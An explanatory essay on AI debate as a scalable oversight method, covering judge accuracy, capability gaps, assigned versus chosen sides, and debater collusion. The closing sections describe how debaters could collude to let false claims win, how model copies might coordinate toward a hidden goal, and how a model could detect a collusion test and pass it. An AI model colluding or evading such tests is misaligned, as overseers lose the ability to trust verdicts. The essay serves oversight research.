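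The tournament's debaters were unequal in skill. They were rated on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and each debater had separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were generally better at arguing for correct answers. Suppose being right is worth 100 points. An honest debater will then beat an equally skilled liar about 64% of the time, but lose about 64% of the time to a liar who is 200 points more skilled. A trial lawyer would expect a skilled enough liar to overcome the advantage of being right, but in an interactive proof no amount of skill can make a false claim win against an opponent who plays perfectly.

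Later evidence for the link between skill and accuracy is weaker. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate, mostly on questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. The judge used in the earlier study may also partly explain the contrast it found between debate and lone advisers. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that this judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time, which made it far too easy to exploit. Debate still did better than a lone adviser in his team's later experiment with a better-calibrated judge.

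### How far can the debaters outstrip the judge?

Even perfectly matched debaters may be much more capable than their judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this gap with models ranging from a small Llama to a version of GPT-4o. They compared how well each model judged and debated with its general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

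More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions, but more capable debaters were no better at making the judge choose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues expected this, since a stronger model playing both sides argues better for the truth as well as against it. These results, like Wang's experiments with judges in training, suggest that a judge's own ability matters more than the size of the capability gap.

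Their projection for a large gap is bleaker. They estimate that debate will produce the right verdict 51.7% of the time if the supervised model is 400 points ahead of its supervisor, a gap at which voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimate already allows for intermediate steps, in which a supervised model goes on to supervise a stronger one. The three other kinds of oversight they studied succeeded only 9% to 14% of the time, but comparing debate with them is misleading because a judge who tosses a coin gets half of all debates right.

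The 51.7% is an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, and each set contributed 20 questions. The models also played their roles from instructions, without any training in debate. I wouldn't rely much on the exact number.

### Why do experiments assign sides?

A lawyer has to argue for the client, while the debaters in the 2018 proposal choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The mathematics is closer to a trial because it assigns each debater a side. In the game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define, one player's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts a claim, and the other's is the probability that the verifier rejects it. The player with the correct side is guaranteed a strategy that earns more on average. This guarantee is also the main reason to think that letting debaters choose their answers would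 work, since debaters who expect to win more often with the truth have an incentive to choose it.

Most experimenters assign sides because two copies of a strong model, if free to choose, would usually pick the same answer, and the judge would rarely have to tell a right answer from a wrong one. When the debater model in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* answered the questions directly, for example, it was right 88% of the time on questions about a text, 84% on questions without one, and 71% on questions with images.

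Assigning sides also shows when judges trust whoever is talking. On the questions without a text, a judge who always agreed with a lone adviser would be right 84% of the time if the adviser chose its own answer, but only half the time if the experimenters chose it by tossing a coin. The coin toss represents a bad case in training, where a system has learned to argue equally well for anything.

Assigning sides distorts the results in two ways. Models trained to be honest tend to argue half-heartedly for answers they think are wrong, so a liar who wanted to win would be more dangerous. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debaters often conceded when they had the wrong answer, and the researchers had to rewrite the debaters' instructions and pick more plausible wrong answers to reduce this. Random assignment also puts wrong answers on easy and hard questions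 alike, while a model that chooses its own answer makes most of its mistakes on hard ones. Judges were worse at catching lone advisers who had chosen a wrong answer than those who had been given one, and researchers suspected that this difference in difficulty was the reason.

### What happens when a debater chooses its answer?

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared two arrangements in which a model argues for the answer it prefers. In *open consultancy*, it argues alone. In *open debate*, an opponent is assigned the other answer. For open debate, the researchers reused the debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

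Judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by advisers who had chosen the right answer and advisers who had chosen the wrong one. With an opponent present, they accepted correct choices somewhat less often but were much better at rejecting wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't improve, and on questions about a text it was lower than in open consultancy.

An opponent may still be useful in training, even if it makes the judge slightly less accurate. Suppose a model chooses correctly 84% of the time. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 90% of the model's choices, whether they are right or wrong, and so reaches the right verdict 77% of the time. With an opponent, the judge accepts 80% of the right choices and 50% of the wrong ones, and reaches the right verdict 75% of the time. Only the second judge gives the model a reason to choose correctly, because the first rewards right and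 wrong choices equally.

The researchers left a fully free choice, as in the 2018 design, to future work. Such a choice is likely to cause difficulty because two copies of a model will often make the same mistake. Neither then argues for the correct answer, and the judge may never hear of it. In principle, training rewards a debater for exposing the mistake, but a debater that believes the wrong answer has no reason to try. An opponent who must disagree, as a defence lawyer must, at least presents the alternative to the judge.

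The debaters might also choose two different wrong answers. The judge then has to reward one of them, and Michael thinks researchers have paid too little attention to how that choice could improve the model. A jury deciding whether a defendant committed a crime doesn't face this problem, because either "yes" or "no" must be correct. Neither does the verifier in the formal game, because it accepts or rejects a single claim.

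### What if the debaters don't want to beat each other?

Both comparisons assume real opponents. A trial is a poor way to find the truth if the defence lawyer secretly wants a conviction, and American federal courts refuse to decide lawsuits the two sides have arranged between themselves. Debate depends even more on opposition. When someone asked Michael whether training debaters to win would also train them to manipulate people, he answered that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point out the manipulation.

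In the proof comparison, Bob is guaranteed to have a strategy that defeats a false claim, but the theorem doesn't ensure that he uses it. The zero-sum reward is meant to make him use it, which works only if he wants the reward. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the original proposal for mentioning the zero-sum rule only briefly, and a later attempt to formalise the game for letting the designer choose what the debaters want. Developers of real systems can choose the reward, but they can't be sure what goals a model will acquire from it.

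In the prime-counting game, a Bob who wants Alice to win can deliberately name a half of the range for which her count is correct, a mistake that a careless Bob might make by accident. Both debaters will have followed the rules. The judge can't detect the collusion by checking more carefully, because the protocol has her check only the steps that the dispute leads to. So if the debaters collude, the guarantee disappears entirely, because any false claim that Bob agrees not to challenge can win.

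Collusion can't earn both debaters more reward, because the total is fixed. If each debate is worth one point, 100 debates are worth 100 points, however the debaters share them. To have a reason to collude, they would need a common goal outside the game, such as getting a program with a hidden weakness approved. Copies of one model might well share such a goal, and they might not even have to communicate, since each could work out what the other would do. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but they don't study the problem.

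A defender of debate can reply that training may stop collusion from developing if the debaters don't collude at the start. Suppose Bob exposes a certain kind of flaw 90% of the time. He wins more often when he exposes it than when he stays silent, so training makes his silence rarer. But if Bob *never* exposes the flaw, training has no such behaviour to reinforce. This is a reason to start debate training early, before a model has goals that its copies could conspire to pursue.

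The reply depends on the judge recognising valid objections. If she wouldn't recognise one, Bob loses nothing by keeping quiet, and training won't discourage his silence. The reply also applies only while the verdicts affect the debaters, so a company that uses debates to vet an AI agent's finished work, without further training, can't count on the same pressure. And by the time debate training begins, a model has usually been through a lot of other training, so its developers would need evidence that it isn't already inclined to collude.

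Researchers could test for collusion by planting errors in Alice's answers. If Bob can find an error when asked privately, but often fails to mention it in a debate that he would win by doing so, he may be holding back. A model that detected the test could still pass it and collude elsewhere, so passing would be weaker evidence against collusion than failing would be for it.
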